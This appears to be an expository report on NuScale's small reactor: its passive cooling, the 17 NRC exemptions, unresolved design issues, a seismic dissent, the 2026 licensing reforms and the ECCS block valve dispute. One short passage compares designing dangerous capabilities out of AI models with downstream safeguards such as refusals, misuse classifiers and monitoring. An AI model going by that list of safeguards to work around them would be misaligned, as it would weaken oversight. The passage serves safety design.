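# Regulatory relief for passive reactor design: NuScale's exemptions, scaled emergency planning zones, and the case for AI models built without dangerous capabilities

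## What the regulator requires and how the NuScale reactor cools itself

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear power plants. Most of its design rules were developed for large reactors that need electric pumps to stay cool in an accident. NuScale Power, an Oregon company, designed a small reactor that uses passive safety, meaning that natural processes such as gravity, condensation and natural circulation perform the safety functions without pumps or outside power. Several existing rules suited this design poorly, so NuScale asked for regulatory relief, which is permission to omit or reduce a protection that the rules otherwise require. When the NRC (2023) certified the design, it granted 17 exemptions. The reasoning behind them may also apply to artificial intelligence (AI) models that developers build without a dangerous capability.

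### Why a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay, which operators cannot prevent. This decay heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power at shutdown, a little over 1 percent after an hour and around half a percent after a day. A large reactor with a heat output of 3,400 megawatts thermal (MWt) would produce more than 200 megawatts of decay heat at first and some 17 megawatts a day later.

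If nothing carries the heat away, the water around the fuel boils off, the fuel melts and radioactive material can escape. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down as intended after an earthquake. A tsunami then knocked out their power supplies, cooling failed, and three cores melted.

Regulators guard against such failures with defence in depth. The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), whose Title 10 contains the NRC's rules, defines this as using two or more independent and redundant layers, so that "no single layer of defense, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". Physical barriers, diverse safety functions, access controls and emergency response all count as layers. In an ordinary plant, they include the metal tubes around the fuel, the reactor vessel, the containment building, the backup cooling systems and the evacuation plan. The layers are meant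 to compensate for uncertainty, since the designers may be wrong about something. An applicant with one excellent layer therefore still has to justify reducing the others.

### The NRC's vocabulary

The General Design Criteria (GDC), in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, are the numbered minimum design requirements for US nuclear plants. Most are short and broad. GDC 17, for example, requires onsite and offsite electric power with enough capacity to keep the core cooled in an accident.

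Equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it during a design-basis accident, a postulated accident the design must withstand, to keep the reactor's pressure boundary intact, shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or limit the radiation dose to people outside the plant. This equipment must meet the NRC's strictest quality rules. Class 1E is the safety-related grade of electrical equipment, and in a conventional plant it usually includes the emergency diesel generators and their batteries. The NRC proposes to delete a longstanding footnote that equates "Class 1E" with "safety-related" because it now considers the link well established, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

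Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a calculation of accident frequencies and consequences from the failure rates of components and people. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by the probability that the protections then fail. Core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year, is the sum over all the sequences that end in damage:

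CDF = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Here each f is the yearly frequency of a starting event, and each p is the probability that core damage follows. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the cooling that should follow fails once in 10,000 demands, that sequence adds one in ten million per year to the sum. The NRC's usual benchmark for the sum is one in 10,000 per year. The sum leaves out any accident that no analyst thought of, however likely it is, which is a good reason not to base a safety case on the sum alone.

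When the NRC staff reviewed NuScale's later design, they considered both whether equipment was safety-related and whether it was risk-significant. Their draft safety evaluation, *Introduction and General Description of the Plant*, sets out four levels of review based on these two classifications. The finding on risk significance drew on PRA, operating experience and the judgement of an expert panel. Items that were neither safety-related nor risk-significant got a light review, mainly to confirm that their failure would not disable a safety-related function. So the depth of the NRC's review already varied with the hazard before any question of waiving a rule arose.

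Doses here are in rem, a unit that weights absorbed radiation by the biological harm it does. One sievert, the international unit, equals 100 rem. The average US resident receives roughly 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources combined.

### When the NRC may waive a rule

An exemption is a formal NRC decision that a named requirement does not apply to a design. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the test for granting one in *§ 50.12 Specific exemptions*, which the NRC last amended in 1985. The exemption must be lawful, present no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with the common defence and security. The case must also involve at least one of six kinds of "special circumstances", which include a conflict with another rule, hardship well beyond what the NRC contemplated when it adopted the requirement, and a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of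 safety.

For passive reactors, the most useful ground for an exemption is that applying the rule "is not necessary to achieve the underlying purpose of the rule". Unlike a hardship claim, which asks the NRC to give weight to cost, this ground concedes nothing on safety, because the applicant argues that the design already achieves the rule's purpose. NuScale made this argument about GDC 17, saying that electric power matters because it runs safety equipment and that its own safety equipment needs none.

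Whether a plant qualifies for an exemption can depend heavily on how broadly the rule's purpose is stated. No plant without electric power could qualify if the purpose of a rule on electric power is simply to have it. If the purpose is to keep the core cool and the containment intact, a plant that does both by other means has a case for an exemption. But if the purpose is stated too broadly, for instance as "safety", a reviewer can no longer tell from it what the applicant must prove.

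An applicant who succeeds on this ground still needs a separate finding of no undue risk. This requirement matters because a design can achieve everything an old rule aimed at and still contain a hazard that the people who wrote the rule never had to consider, since no reactor of their time worked that way.

NuScale applied under Part 52, which covers standard designs, but the design criteria are in Part 50. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a request for exemption from another part's rules is judged by that part's exemption test, so § 50.12 applied. The NRC has since included the underlying-purpose ground in Part 53, its newer licensing framework, under *§ 53.080 Specific exemptions*.

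On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without separate exemption requests, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes. Applicants would still have to justify each departure, but could do so within the licence application. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable", and expected the commissioners to take up a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

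### Inside one module

NuScale's reactor, which the company calls a power module, is a pressurised-water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to a second water circuit that makes steam for a turbine. In most such plants, large pipes connect the reactor vessel to separate steam generators, and pumps circulate the water. NuScale put the core, the steam generators and the pressuriser, which controls the water's pressure, inside a single vessel. The design has no large external pipes, so it rules out the accident in which one breaks and rapidly empties the reactor, but smaller leaks can still happen.

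The core holds 16 control rod assemblies and 37 fuel assemblies, which are much like those in ordinary plants but shorter. Water heated by the core becomes less dense and rises through a central channel. At the top it turns and flows down over the outside of the steam generator tubes, which coil around the channel. There it gives up heat, becomes denser and sinks to the bottom of the vessel, where it re-enters the core. The difference in density between the rising and sinking water drives the flow at full power, so the design has no reactor coolant pumps. During startup, an auxiliary system heats the water to establish the flow.

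Water from the turbine circuit boils inside the coiled tubes and leaves as superheated steam. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the reactor's own water runs inside the tubes and the steam forms outside them.

The reactor water also contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons. Operators lower its concentration as the fuel burns up, which keeps the chain reaction steady with less use of the control rods. Boron also helps keep the chain reaction from restarting after shutdown, but only where it is present. When borated water boils, the steam leaves nearly all of the boron behind.

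The containment is a second steel vessel that fits closely around the reactor vessel. Most US plants have a containment the size of a large building, but NuScale's is a pressure vessel. During normal operation it holds a vacuum, which insulates the hot reactor vessel. All the modules in a plant stand partly submerged in one pool below ground level. This pool is the plant's ultimate heat sink, meaning it takes in heat when every normal route for removing it has failed. In the later design, the pool is the only safety-related system that modules share, and it must be able to absorb the heat from an accident in one module while the others shut down.

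### How the module cools itself in an emergency

Two passive systems can move decay heat into the pool. If normal feedwater fails but the reactor vessel has not leaked, the decay heat removal system connects the steam generators to condensers under the pool's surface. Water boils in the generator tubes, turns back to liquid in the condensers and returns by gravity. Each module has two of these circuits, and either one can remove all the decay heat.

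If the reactor vessel leaks, the module turns to its emergency core cooling system (ECCS). In NuScale this is a set of valves that let steam out of the reactor vessel and let condensed water flow back in. It has no pump and no tank of reserve water. In the certified design the sequence runs as follows:

1. The control rods drop and stop the chain reaction, and isolation valves seal the containment.
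2. Once the pressure in the reactor vessel has fallen far enough, three vent valves at the top of the vessel open and release steam into the containment.
3. The steam meets the containment's inner wall, which the pool keeps cool, and condenses. Its heat passes through the steel into the pool.
4. The condensed water collects at the bottom of the containment, around the outside of the reactor vessel.
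5. Two recirculation valves in the side of the reactor vessel let this water back in. It flows down to the core, boils, and begins the circuit again.

The recirculation valves sit higher than the core, so the water left in the vessel keeps the fuel covered. The containment holds the water in, so the same water can circulate repeatedly while only heat leaves. The initial burst of steam sharply raises the pressure and temperature, and the containment must be strong enough to withstand both.

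In the later design, the pool holds enough water to cool the modules for at least 72 hours before anyone has to add more. A rough calculation shows why this is possible. Six modules of that design produce 1,500 MWt at full power and, one day after shutdown, perhaps 7 or 8 megawatts of decay heat. One megawatt boils away about 38 tonnes of water a day, so the six together would boil off somewhat under 300 tonnes a day, and only after heating the whole pool to boiling point.

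Natural forces are weak. A pump can overcome more flow resistance than the designer predicted, but a column of slightly denser water may not be able to. Accurate predictions of levels, pressures and flows therefore matter more than they would in a conventional plant. NuScale ran tests at an integrated test facility, and NRC staff observed some of them. After the first results and analyses, the company raised the pool's starting water level and the containment's design pressure to cover uncertainties. The passive system also depends on moving parts, because valves must open to start the sequence described above.

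### Two designs and two kinds of approval

NuScale's technology began as a small reactor concept at Oregon State University in the early 2000s. The company applied for certification on 31 December 2016, and the NRC staff finished their safety report in August 2020. After a 105-day public comment period in 2021, the certification took effect on 21 February 2023. It covers a plant of up to 12 modules, each producing 160 megawatts of heat (MWt) and 50 megawatts of electricity (MWe). The design is called US600 because the full plant produces 600 MWe.

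By then, NuScale had applied for approval of a more powerful version, the US460. The NRC accepted that application for review in July 2023 and approved the design on 29 May 2025.

| | US600 | US460 |
|---|---|---|
| NRC decision | Design certification | Standard design approval |
| Effective date | 21 February 2023 | 29 May 2025 |
| Heat per module | 160 MWt | 250 MWt |
| Electricity per module | 50 MWe | 77 MWe |
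| Maximum number of modules | 12 | 6 |
| Maximum plant output | 600 MWe | 462 MWe |
| ECCS vent valves | 3 | 2 |
| ECCS recirculation valves | 2 | 2 |

A design certification carries more legal weight than a standard design approval. The Commission adopts a certification as a regulation after public notice and comment. A company that later applies to build the design can cite the certification, and the NRC will reopen the issues it resolved only on narrow grounds. A standard design approval is a decision by the NRC staff. An applicant can cite it too, but the NRC's *Standard Design Approval for the NuScale Power Company, LLC US460 Power Plant* states that it does not commit the agency to issue any later permit or licence, and it leaves the Commission and its licensing boards free to examine the design again.

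The approval is also shorter, lasting 15 years, to May 2040, compared with the 40 years that Power Magazine gives for design certifications. gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reported an NRC proposal to remove the expiry date from standard design approvals.

The NRC issued a standard design approval for NuScale's 50 MWe module in September 2020. World Nuclear News' *ENTRA1 teams up with Sargent & Lundy for SMR deployment* (2026) gives that month as the date of the NRC's first approval but attaches it to the 77 MWe module. Thermal power increased from 160 MWt in the smaller module to 250 MWt in the larger, and decay heat rises in proportion to power, so a safety finding about the smaller module does not automatically hold for the larger one.

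No NuScale plant appears to be under construction as of late 2026. A project for six 77 MWe modules at Idaho National Laboratory ended in November 2023. Utility Dive reports that the target price of its power had risen towards $90 per megawatt-hour and that too few local utilities wanted to buy it. The Romanian project at Doicești, also for six modules, is the furthest along. Shareholders of the nuclear operator Nuclearelectrica approved the final investment decision in February 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Final Investment Decision taken for Romanian SMR project* (2026). In the United States, NuScale's commercial partner ENTRA1 has an agreement with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, for up to 6 gigawatts, but the plants are still only planned.

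In September 2026, the NRC issued TVA the first US construction permit for a commercial small modular reactor, but the permit is for a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor by GE Vernova Hitachi (*NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). NuScale's module has no operating record yet, so the evidence that it will cool itself comes from tests and calculation.

### The parallel question for AI models

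AI developers also have to decide where to put their protections. If a language model's training data includes detailed methods for making a pathogen more dangerous, the model may acquire an ability that its developer does not want users to have. Designed inability means that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability because of how its developer built it, for example by filtering the training data. Downstream safeguards are protections that developers add around a finished model. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that detect misuse, monitoring, limits on access, and security for the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A model that has learned the methods but refuses to share them depends on these safeguards, roughly as a conventional reactor depends on its pumps, while a model that never learned them might need fewer safeguards.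 For both reactors and AI models, the question is which later protections may be dropped if a hazard is designed out.

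## Judging the exemptions and the issues left open

NuScale requested 17 exemptions for the US600, including one from GDC 17, the criterion on electric power. The NRC granted all of them, but the cases for them were not equally strong. The agency also declined to settle three issues, and one of its employees disputed the analysis of the reactor building.

### Three kinds of argument

Some of NuScale's requests concerned a hazard or a piece of equipment that its design does not have. More often, the design had the same problem as other reactors, but NuScale solved it differently. In two cases, the design did not achieve what the rule required, and NuScale argued that the consequences were tolerable.

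The certification rule discusses only four of the requests at length: electric power, staffing, leak testing and GDC 27. It lists the others by regulation. The sorting in this table is therefore an interpretation based on what each rule requires and how the module works.

| Argument | Requirement | Why NuScale's case differs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard or system absent | GDCs 17 and 18, and parts of GDCs 34, 35, 38, 41 and 44: electric power | No safety function needs electricity |
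| | GDC 40: tests of containment heat removal | Heat passes through the steel wall, so there is no separate system to run |
| | Appendix K: models of emergency cooling | The core stays under water, so some accident stages in the models do not occur |
| | § 50.34(f)(2)(xx): power for pressuriser relief valves, block valves and level indicators | The design has no power-operated relief valves |
| | § 50.34(f)(2)(xiii): power for pressuriser heaters | Emergency cooling does not use the heaters |
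| Purpose met by other means | §§ 50.46a and 50.34(f)(2)(vi): venting gas from the reactor | The ECCS valves already open the top of the vessel |
| | § 50.62(c)(1): backup if the reactor fails to trip | The protection system has built-in diversity |
| | GDC 33: replacing lost coolant | The containment catches the water and valves return it |
| | § 50.54(m): control room staffing | The NRC set a different minimum crew |
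| | GDC 52 and Appendix J, Type A: whole-containment leak test | Other tests and inspections look for leaks |
| | GDCs 55, 56 and 57: containment isolation | The isolation valves have a different layout |
| | § 50.34(f)(2)(xiv)(E): isolating the containment evacuation system | Signals other than high radiation close the valves |
| | § 50.46: fuel cladding material | The fuel uses an alloy that the rule does not name |
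| | § 50.34(f)(2)(viii): sampling after an accident | Instruments supply the information |
| | GDC 19: control room | The modules stay shut down and cool without a second set of full controls |
| Consequence judged tolerable | § 50.44: combustible gas control | The containment can withstand the gas burning |
| | GDC 27: reactivity control | A return to low power leaves the fuel within its limits |

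Five of the requests involve § 50.34(f), which contains requirements the NRC wrote after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In that accident, a relief valve on the pressuriser stuck open and operators misread the water level. Rules about relief valves and pressuriser heaters unsurprisingly fit a reactor without pumps poorly.

If an exemption is justified by the absence of equipment, a reviewer can check that against the drawings. The argument fails if someone later adds the missing equipment or gives existing equipment a safety role. If a substitute meets the rule's purpose, the plant has to keep that substitute working for decades. The two exemptions justified by tolerable consequences depend most on calculation, because the event the rule was meant to prevent can still happen.

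The certification limits later changes that could undermine an exemption. It divides the design information into two tiers. Changing Tier 1, the certified part, requires a new rule or another exemption. A plant owner may change Tier 2 without asking the NRC first, but only if the change meets a set of safety criteria. Anyone relying on an exemption therefore needs to know which tier contains the features that justified it.

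### Replacing the whole-containment leak test

GDC 52 requires a containment that operators can test for leaks at its design pressure, and Appendix J to Part 50 requires them to carry out the tests. In a Type A test, they pressurise the whole containment with air and measure how fast the air escapes. Type B and Type C tests check places where leaks are likely, such as seals, hatches and isolation valves. According to the NRC, the purpose of GDC 52 is to ensure that the containment stays leak-tight and that any leakage remains below the allowable rate.

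A Type A test can detect unanticipated leaks in places that local tests don't check. NuScale therefore had to show that it had another way to detect an unknown leak path through the vessel wall.

The company pointed to two features. First, the containment will be a pressure vessel, which must pass a pressure test before it enters service. Workers fill it with water at the design pressure, and any visible leak counts as a failure, so the test would reveal flaws in the design or fabrication. Second, inspectors can examine the entire vessel, inside and outside, for damage from ageing. In many conventional plants, the containment is a concrete building with a steel liner, and inspectors can't see the side of the liner that faces the concrete.

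The NRC staff accepted four measures in place of the Type A test:

- a pressure test before the vessel enters service
- Type B and Type C tests at each refuelling
- periodic inspections during the vessel's life
- direct observation of the entire vessel for damage or unknown leak paths.

These measures do not exactly replace a Type A test, which produces a leak rate that engineers can compare with the allowable one. The water test relies on what people can see and is done only once, so later confidence in the vessel wall comes from inspection. This seems reasonable for a steel vessel with no hidden surfaces, but it would be much less so if inspectors skipped the parts that were hard to reach. The NRC made NuScale's technical report on the tests and inspections part of the certification rule, so it is legally binding.

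An exemption from a design requirement does not automatically exempt a plant's owner from the matching operating duty. The 2021 draft rule listed the exemption from GDC 52 but not the one from the Type A test in Appendix J, so a future owner would have had to perform a test the plant was not designed for. After a commenter noticed the omission, the NRC added the second exemption to the final rule. It did not ask for further comments because it had already raised the question of whether NuScale needed Type A testing in the draft, and nobody had objected.

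### Six operators for 12 modules

The NRC treats each NuScale module as a separate nuclear power unit because each can run independently of the others. Under § 50.54(m), every unit with fuel in it needs a licensed operator at its controls, so a 12-module plant would need at least 12 operators. The rule's table of minimum crews also doesn't cover running more than two units from one control room.

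In September 2015, NuScale proposed that six licensed operators run up to 12 modules from one control room. The proposal still met § 50.54(k), a separate requirement to keep a licensed operator at the controls while a reactor is running. It was also consistent with a 2011 NRC staff paper on staffing small and multi-module plants.

The NRC accepted the smaller crew, attributing the reduced need for staff to the new ways the design performs its key safety functions. It wrote an alternative staffing table into the certification rather than waiving § 50.54(m) outright. Anyone who builds a US600 plant under the certification can use that table without requesting an exemption, but must still maintain a minimum crew. The rule's purpose still applies, because a plant without pumps still needs people to monitor it. The table is a useful model for relief from such rules.

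With six operators for 12 modules, the crew could not give each module its full attention if an earthquake or a grid failure affected all of them at once. The staffing relief therefore depends on the modules reaching a safe state without help, much as the exemption from GDC 17 does. If later analysis showed that an accident could require operators to act quickly on several modules, the crew size would need another review.

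### Shield walls and the gas monitoring loop

The NRC left three parts of the US600 design unresolved because NuScale had not supplied enough information about them. The certification does not protect these parts from later challenge, and the company that applies to build the plant must supply the missing information. In each case, the NRC judged that waiting for it would have no demonstrable effect on safety or standardisation.

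One of these issues concerns the radiation shield wall between the module bays and the steam gallery, where the main steam lines run. Steam lines, feedwater lines and ventilation ducts pass through this wall, and radiation can pass through the openings, but NuScale's dose calculations assumed the wall was solid. The NRC therefore could not confirm that workers' doses would stay within the limits for each zone. The same assumption affects the dose estimates for the public and for equipment that must survive radiation.

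The NRC also left open the question of leakage from the combustible gas monitoring loop, which operators would use after an accident to measure gases such as hydrogen in the containment. The loop extends outside the containment, so a leak could release radioactive gas. Isolating the loop again could be dangerous, because a worker has to go to the isolation valve and close it by hand, and nobody had calculated the dose there. A future applicant must show either that doses remain acceptable or that someone can safely close the valve. A reviewer who looked only at the cooling system could easily miss this hazard, because it comes from the monitoring equipment.

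### Oscillations in the steam generator

The third open issue is more serious for a passive reactor, since it could affect the cooling systems that the rest of the safety case relies on. NuScale's steam generators boil water inside long coiled tubes, where the flow can become unstable. If slightly less water enters a tube, it boils sooner, and the tube contains more steam. After a short delay, this changes the resistance to flow further along the tube. The delayed change can then reverse the change in incoming flow, producing swings called density wave oscillations that sustain themselves or grow. In a severe case, water can flow backwards through the tube's inlet.

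NuScale put a flow restrictor at the inlet of each tube. It adds resistance where the water is still liquid, which helps to steady the flow. Successive versions of the application made weaker claims about what the restrictors would achieve:

- Revision 2 stated that the device "precludes density wave oscillations".
- Revision 3 stated that the restrictors reduce oscillations "to acceptable limits".
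- Revision 4.1, from June 2020, stated that they "reduce the potential for density wave oscillations".

The change in wording created new work for NuScale. If the restrictors prevent oscillations altogether, nobody needs to calculate the damage that oscillations might do. Once NuScale accepted that oscillations could occur, it needed a reliable way to predict them and evidence that the restrictors and tubes would survive, but it had provided neither.

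NuScale had tested several conceptual designs of the restrictor, but only with water flowing forwards and without oscillations. This was probably because the restrictor was originally claimed to prevent oscillations, in which case it would never experience reverse flow. These tests cannot show whether a restrictor would survive repeated flow reversals.

The NRC staff had also relied on the earlier wording in Revisions 2 and 3, and assumed in three sections of their safety report that oscillations would be absent or minimal. They noticed the gaps only after issuing an advanced version of the report. They also found that Revision 4 described NuScale's computer code, NRELAP5, as validated for predicting these oscillations, but neither the section it cited nor a related technical report contained such validation. NuScale corrected the text in June 2020 and left the method for a future applicant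 to develop.

The NRC concluded that NuScale had not shown compliance with GDC 4, which covers the conditions and forces that equipment must withstand, or GDC 31, which covers preventing fractures in the reactor's pressure boundary. Pieces of a broken restrictor, or the oscillations themselves, could damage several steam generator tubes. Such damage could disrupt the natural circulation of the reactor water and interfere with the decay heat removal system and the ECCS. NuScale's accident analyses did not include such a failure.

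Even so, the NRC called this an isolated issue that a later applicant could resolve. The missing engineering work may be isolated, since it concerns one component and one method of analysis, but the risk seems less so, because a failure could affect both of the systems that remove decay heat. The NRC accepted the rest of NuScale's programme for assessing vibration, which includes further tests of the tubes and measurements when the first plant starts up.

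This history suggests that when an applicant weakens a claim, reviewers should find every analysis and test plan that relied on the stronger version. The revised claim may be accurate while the rest of the safety case still depends on the old one.

### The same issues in the US460

The three issues remain open for anyone who wants to build the certified US600. NuScale took a different approach to gas monitoring for the US460, which was reviewed separately. NuScale Power's *NuScale US460 Plant Standard Design Approval Application* (2025) requested an exemption from the requirement to monitor combustible gas. Without that requirement, operators would not need to open a loop outside the containment after an accident and then close it again, but they would lose a source of information.

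The other two issues are harder to resolve with an exemption, because every plant needs working shielding and steam generators. The US460's steam generators must also carry more heat, so they need their own flow stability analysis.

According to the NRC staff's draft evaluation, the US460 application had to comply with the regulations or justify an exemption. The draft also allows for items that a company must complete when it applies to build a particular plant. The May 2025 approval therefore does not by itself show that NuScale completed all the work on shielding and oscillations. A prospective owner should check the status of both issues in the final evaluation and the list of remaining items.

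For its revised design, NuScale again asked for relief from GDC 52 and added requests for exemptions from two rules on fractures in the reactor vessel.

### A dissent on the seismic analysis

On 17 September 2020, shortly after the staff finished their safety report, the NRC received a Differing Professional Opinion, a formal way for its employees to dispute an agency position. The submitter questioned how NuScale had evaluated the reactor building's margin against an earthquake stronger than the one in its design basis. The building contains the pool that absorbs heat from every module, so serious structural damage could affect all of them at once.

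Part of the dispute concerned averaging the forces and bending moments that a computer model calculates at many points in a building. Some points show sharp peaks. Engineers may average the results across a section of wall because a real structure can spread a concentrated load, but averaging over too wide a section could hide a place where the load exceeds the wall's strength.

A review panel examined the dissent and reported in April 2021. The director of the NRC's reactor licensing office agreed with the panel that the design was complete and acceptable for certification. The dissenter appealed to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official.

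The Executive Director ruled on the appeal in February 2022 and ordered the licensing office to document its evaluation of the averaging method and consider whether its guidance needed to change. In May 2022, the office's director replied that the earlier assessment was sufficient, the existing guidance was adequate, and neither the safety report nor the 2020 design approval needed revision. The NRC then certified the building, describing the averaging method as realistic engineering practice.

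The appeal produced a fuller explanation but did not change the conclusion. The dissenter had a panel, a decision and an appeal, and the agency described the dispute in its public rule. However, the same office that had accepted the analysis also reassessed it, so the second finding is less independent than the number of steps might suggest.

### The 2026 proposal to replace some exemptions

In July 2026, the NRC proposed dropping separate exemption requests for departures from the GDCs, as part of a larger package that also covers emergency planning. Nuclear News described reducing or eliminating exemptions as a recurring theme of the package.

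In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC argued that many of its detailed criteria reflect the knowledge and technology of their time. Applicants can already seek exemptions from outdated criteria, but doing so adds cost and uncertainty. Companies had consistently told the agency that overly rigid requirements discourage new designs. The NRC decided against rewriting each requirement separately because this would take a great deal of work and might have unintended effects on operating plants.

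The NRC says it would review the justification for a departure from the GDCs as it does now, but with less paperwork. This would have helped NuScale with some of its requests, though only six of the 17 concerned GDCs alone. Most of the others involved requirements elsewhere in Part 50.

For those requirements, the NRC proposed new sections §§ 50.220 and 52.220, which would let applicants replace existing acceptance criteria, such as limits on temperature or pressure, with alternatives based on risk or performance. The design would still need adequate defence in depth and sufficient safety margins. The agency would keep a record of the alternatives it approved so that later applicants could use them. It would also revise GDC 28, on reactivity limits, to let applicants analyse an accident other than the ejected or dropped control rod specified in the current text.

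According to NRC slides on the proposal, these alternatives would have a "lower entry threshold than an exemption" because an applicant would not need to show special circumstances. When NuScale argued that a rule was unnecessary to achieve its underlying purpose, it had to identify that purpose and explain how the design met it. Without that step, an applicant might propose a reasonable new criterion but overlook something the old one protected against. The requirement to preserve defence in depth and safety margins should reduce this risk, but both terms leave a lot to judgement.

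The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the independent expert committee that reviews reactor designs for the NRC, supported the overall approach. But in its 24 July letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee warned that such broad, rapid changes could contradict one another and that removing detailed requirements could introduce new safety vulnerabilities. It asked the staff to look for gaps and inconsistencies before completing the rule.

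Draft guidance in the package states that compliance with Part 50 or Part 52 inherently provides adequate defence in depth. The ACRS accepted this for the large reactors for which the NRC originally wrote Part 50, but not necessarily for advanced designs with passive safety systems and little operating experience. It suggested that such designs might need a separate assessment. The concern seems well founded, because an applicant that departs from several of the old criteria cannot also rely on them to show that it has enough layers of protection.

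In November 2026, the NRC announced a rule to focus ACRS reviews on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee would still review first-of-a-kind designs, but it might pay less attention to a later design that resembled an approved one, even if that design relied on several alternative criteria.

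The NRC published the July proposal in the Federal Register on 16 July 2026 and allowed 45 days for comments. On 28 October, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different rule, on using test data from government reactor programmes, was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order. The July proposal had not been finalised at the start of December, so applicants must still request an exemption to depart from a GDC.

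## Checking the valves on which passive cooling depends

NuScale also obtained relief for the US600 outside its 17 exemptions. This relief concerns the five ECCS valves, which must open for the module to cool itself after a leak. Each valve contains a small device that stops it from opening too early, and NuScale did not want to assume in its accident analyses that this device could fail. The NRC staff disagreed, and the dispute went to the Commission, the panel of up to five members that heads the agency.

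### Four valves in one

Each of the three vent valves and two recirculation valves is really an assembly of four valves:

- The main valve is the large opening between the reactor vessel and the containment. Water pressure in a small control chamber holds it shut.
- The trip valve drains the control chamber into the containment so that the main valve can open. A solenoid, a type of electromagnet, keeps the trip valve closed.
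- The reset valve, also worked by a solenoid, refills the chamber to close the main valve again.
- The inadvertent actuation block valve, or block valve, can stop the chamber from draining even when the trip valve is open.

If the power fails, the solenoid releases the trip valve, which opens, so the ECCS can start without electricity. But without the block valve, a power failure at full reactor pressure would open the main valves immediately, and the reactor would lose water quickly as steam and hot water rushed into the containment.

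The block valve, which is normally open, contains a spring and responds to the pressure difference between the reactor vessel and the containment. If the trip valve opens while the difference is large, the block valve must close at once and seal fully to keep the main valve shut. Once the difference falls far enough, the spring reopens the block valve, the chamber drains, and the main valve opens. Cooling starts too early if the block valve fails to close, and could be delayed or prevented if it sticks shut.

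NuScale's relief from the electric power rules makes the block valves more important. The power supply to the trip valves is not safety-related, so analysts cannot rely on it in the accident analyses and instead assume that it has already failed. As a result, all five block valves are called on to operate in most design-basis accidents.

The hardest case is a single main valve opening by mistake at high pressure, when the other four block valves have to hold. According to *Proposed Recommendation for ACRS Review of NuScale Power, LLC, Design Certification Application* (Kirchner, 2020), a recirculation valve opening by mistake produces the highest containment pressure of any design-basis event. If one of the remaining block valves also failed, two main valves would be open at high pressure, which the NRC staff calculated could push the fuel past its thermal limits and raise peak containment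 pressure further.

NuScale replied that the core would not be damaged, but its PRA counted core damage only if the metal around the fuel exceeded 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). For events that a plant should expect during its life, GDC 10 requires enough margin to prevent any fuel damage. NuScale had classed the mistaken opening of a main valve as such an event, so a double failure could violate GDC 10 without melting the core.

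### Active or passive?

The single failure criterion requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails. Appendix K also requires applicants to assume the most damaging single failure of emergency cooling equipment. NuScale assumed that a main valve could fail to open, but not that a block valve could fail to close.

Much of the argument depended on how a 1977 NRC staff paper distinguished active from passive failures. It defined an active failure as the failure of a part that has to move, or an unintended movement, and a passive failure as a leak or a mechanical fault that affects a flow path. For emergency cooling, the staff normally assume an active failure in the short term and consider passive failures only later in an accident. Yet the paper's example of a passive failure was a simple check valve, which allows flow in only one direction, failing to move when it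 should. The staff apparently considered such a failure too unlikely to count.

In 1994 the NRC tightened this policy for passive plants, where weak natural forces may not move a check valve reliably. Applicants had to treat check valves as active unless test or operating data showed that they were as reliable as passive parts.

NuScale argued that its block valve was like the check valve in the 1977 paper. It said the 1994 policy covered only valves that work at low pressure differences, whereas a large pressure difference drives the block valve shut. It also said the 1977 paper allowed it to argue from the valve's design and function, without reliability data.

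Margaret Doane, then the NRC's most senior staff official, put the staff's case to the Commission in *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power LLC's Inadvertent Actuation* (2019), a paper known as SECY-19-0036. She wrote that the block valve was more complicated than a check valve and had no operating record. Its spring pushes against the pressure that is supposed to close it. Hot borated water may also flash into steam as the valve operates, and the valve has to seal the first time.

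NuScale compared the block valve with the small pilot valves that control steam relief valves in boiling-water reactors. The pilot valves have a long operating record, but they work in steam, can act more slowly and are normally closed. NuScale also compared the block valve with relief valves at two Illinois plants. An NRC panel had accepted those valves' failure to reclose as passive, but it had extensive test results to rely on.

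The staff also rejected the idea that strict manufacturing and testing codes were enough. Safety-related valves already have to meet these codes, so the same reasoning could justify leaving spare pumps, pipes and valves out of any emergency cooling system. This seems to be the staff's best argument, because it shows how widely the exception could apply.

### The Commission's decision

Doane gave the Commission three options:

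1. Let NuScale show that the whole scenario was unlikely, for example by proving that the power supply to the trip valves was so reliable that the block valves would rarely be needed.
2. Apply the single failure criterion. NuScale could then redo its analyses, change the design or request an exemption.
3. Accept NuScale's request and make an exception for the block valve.

The staff recommended pursuing the first two. Many of those involved thought the third would weaken defence in depth, although they expected the design to meet the Commission's risk goals either way. NuScale preferred a specific exception because it would settle the matter fastest, and it considered the power supply route uncertain.

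On 2 July 2019, the Commission in effect chose the third option, telling the staff to review the accident analyses without assuming that a block valve would fail to close. The NRC's *Transient and Accident Analyses* quotes the Commission's reason, which was that this approach was consistent with its safety goals and its policy on using risk information.

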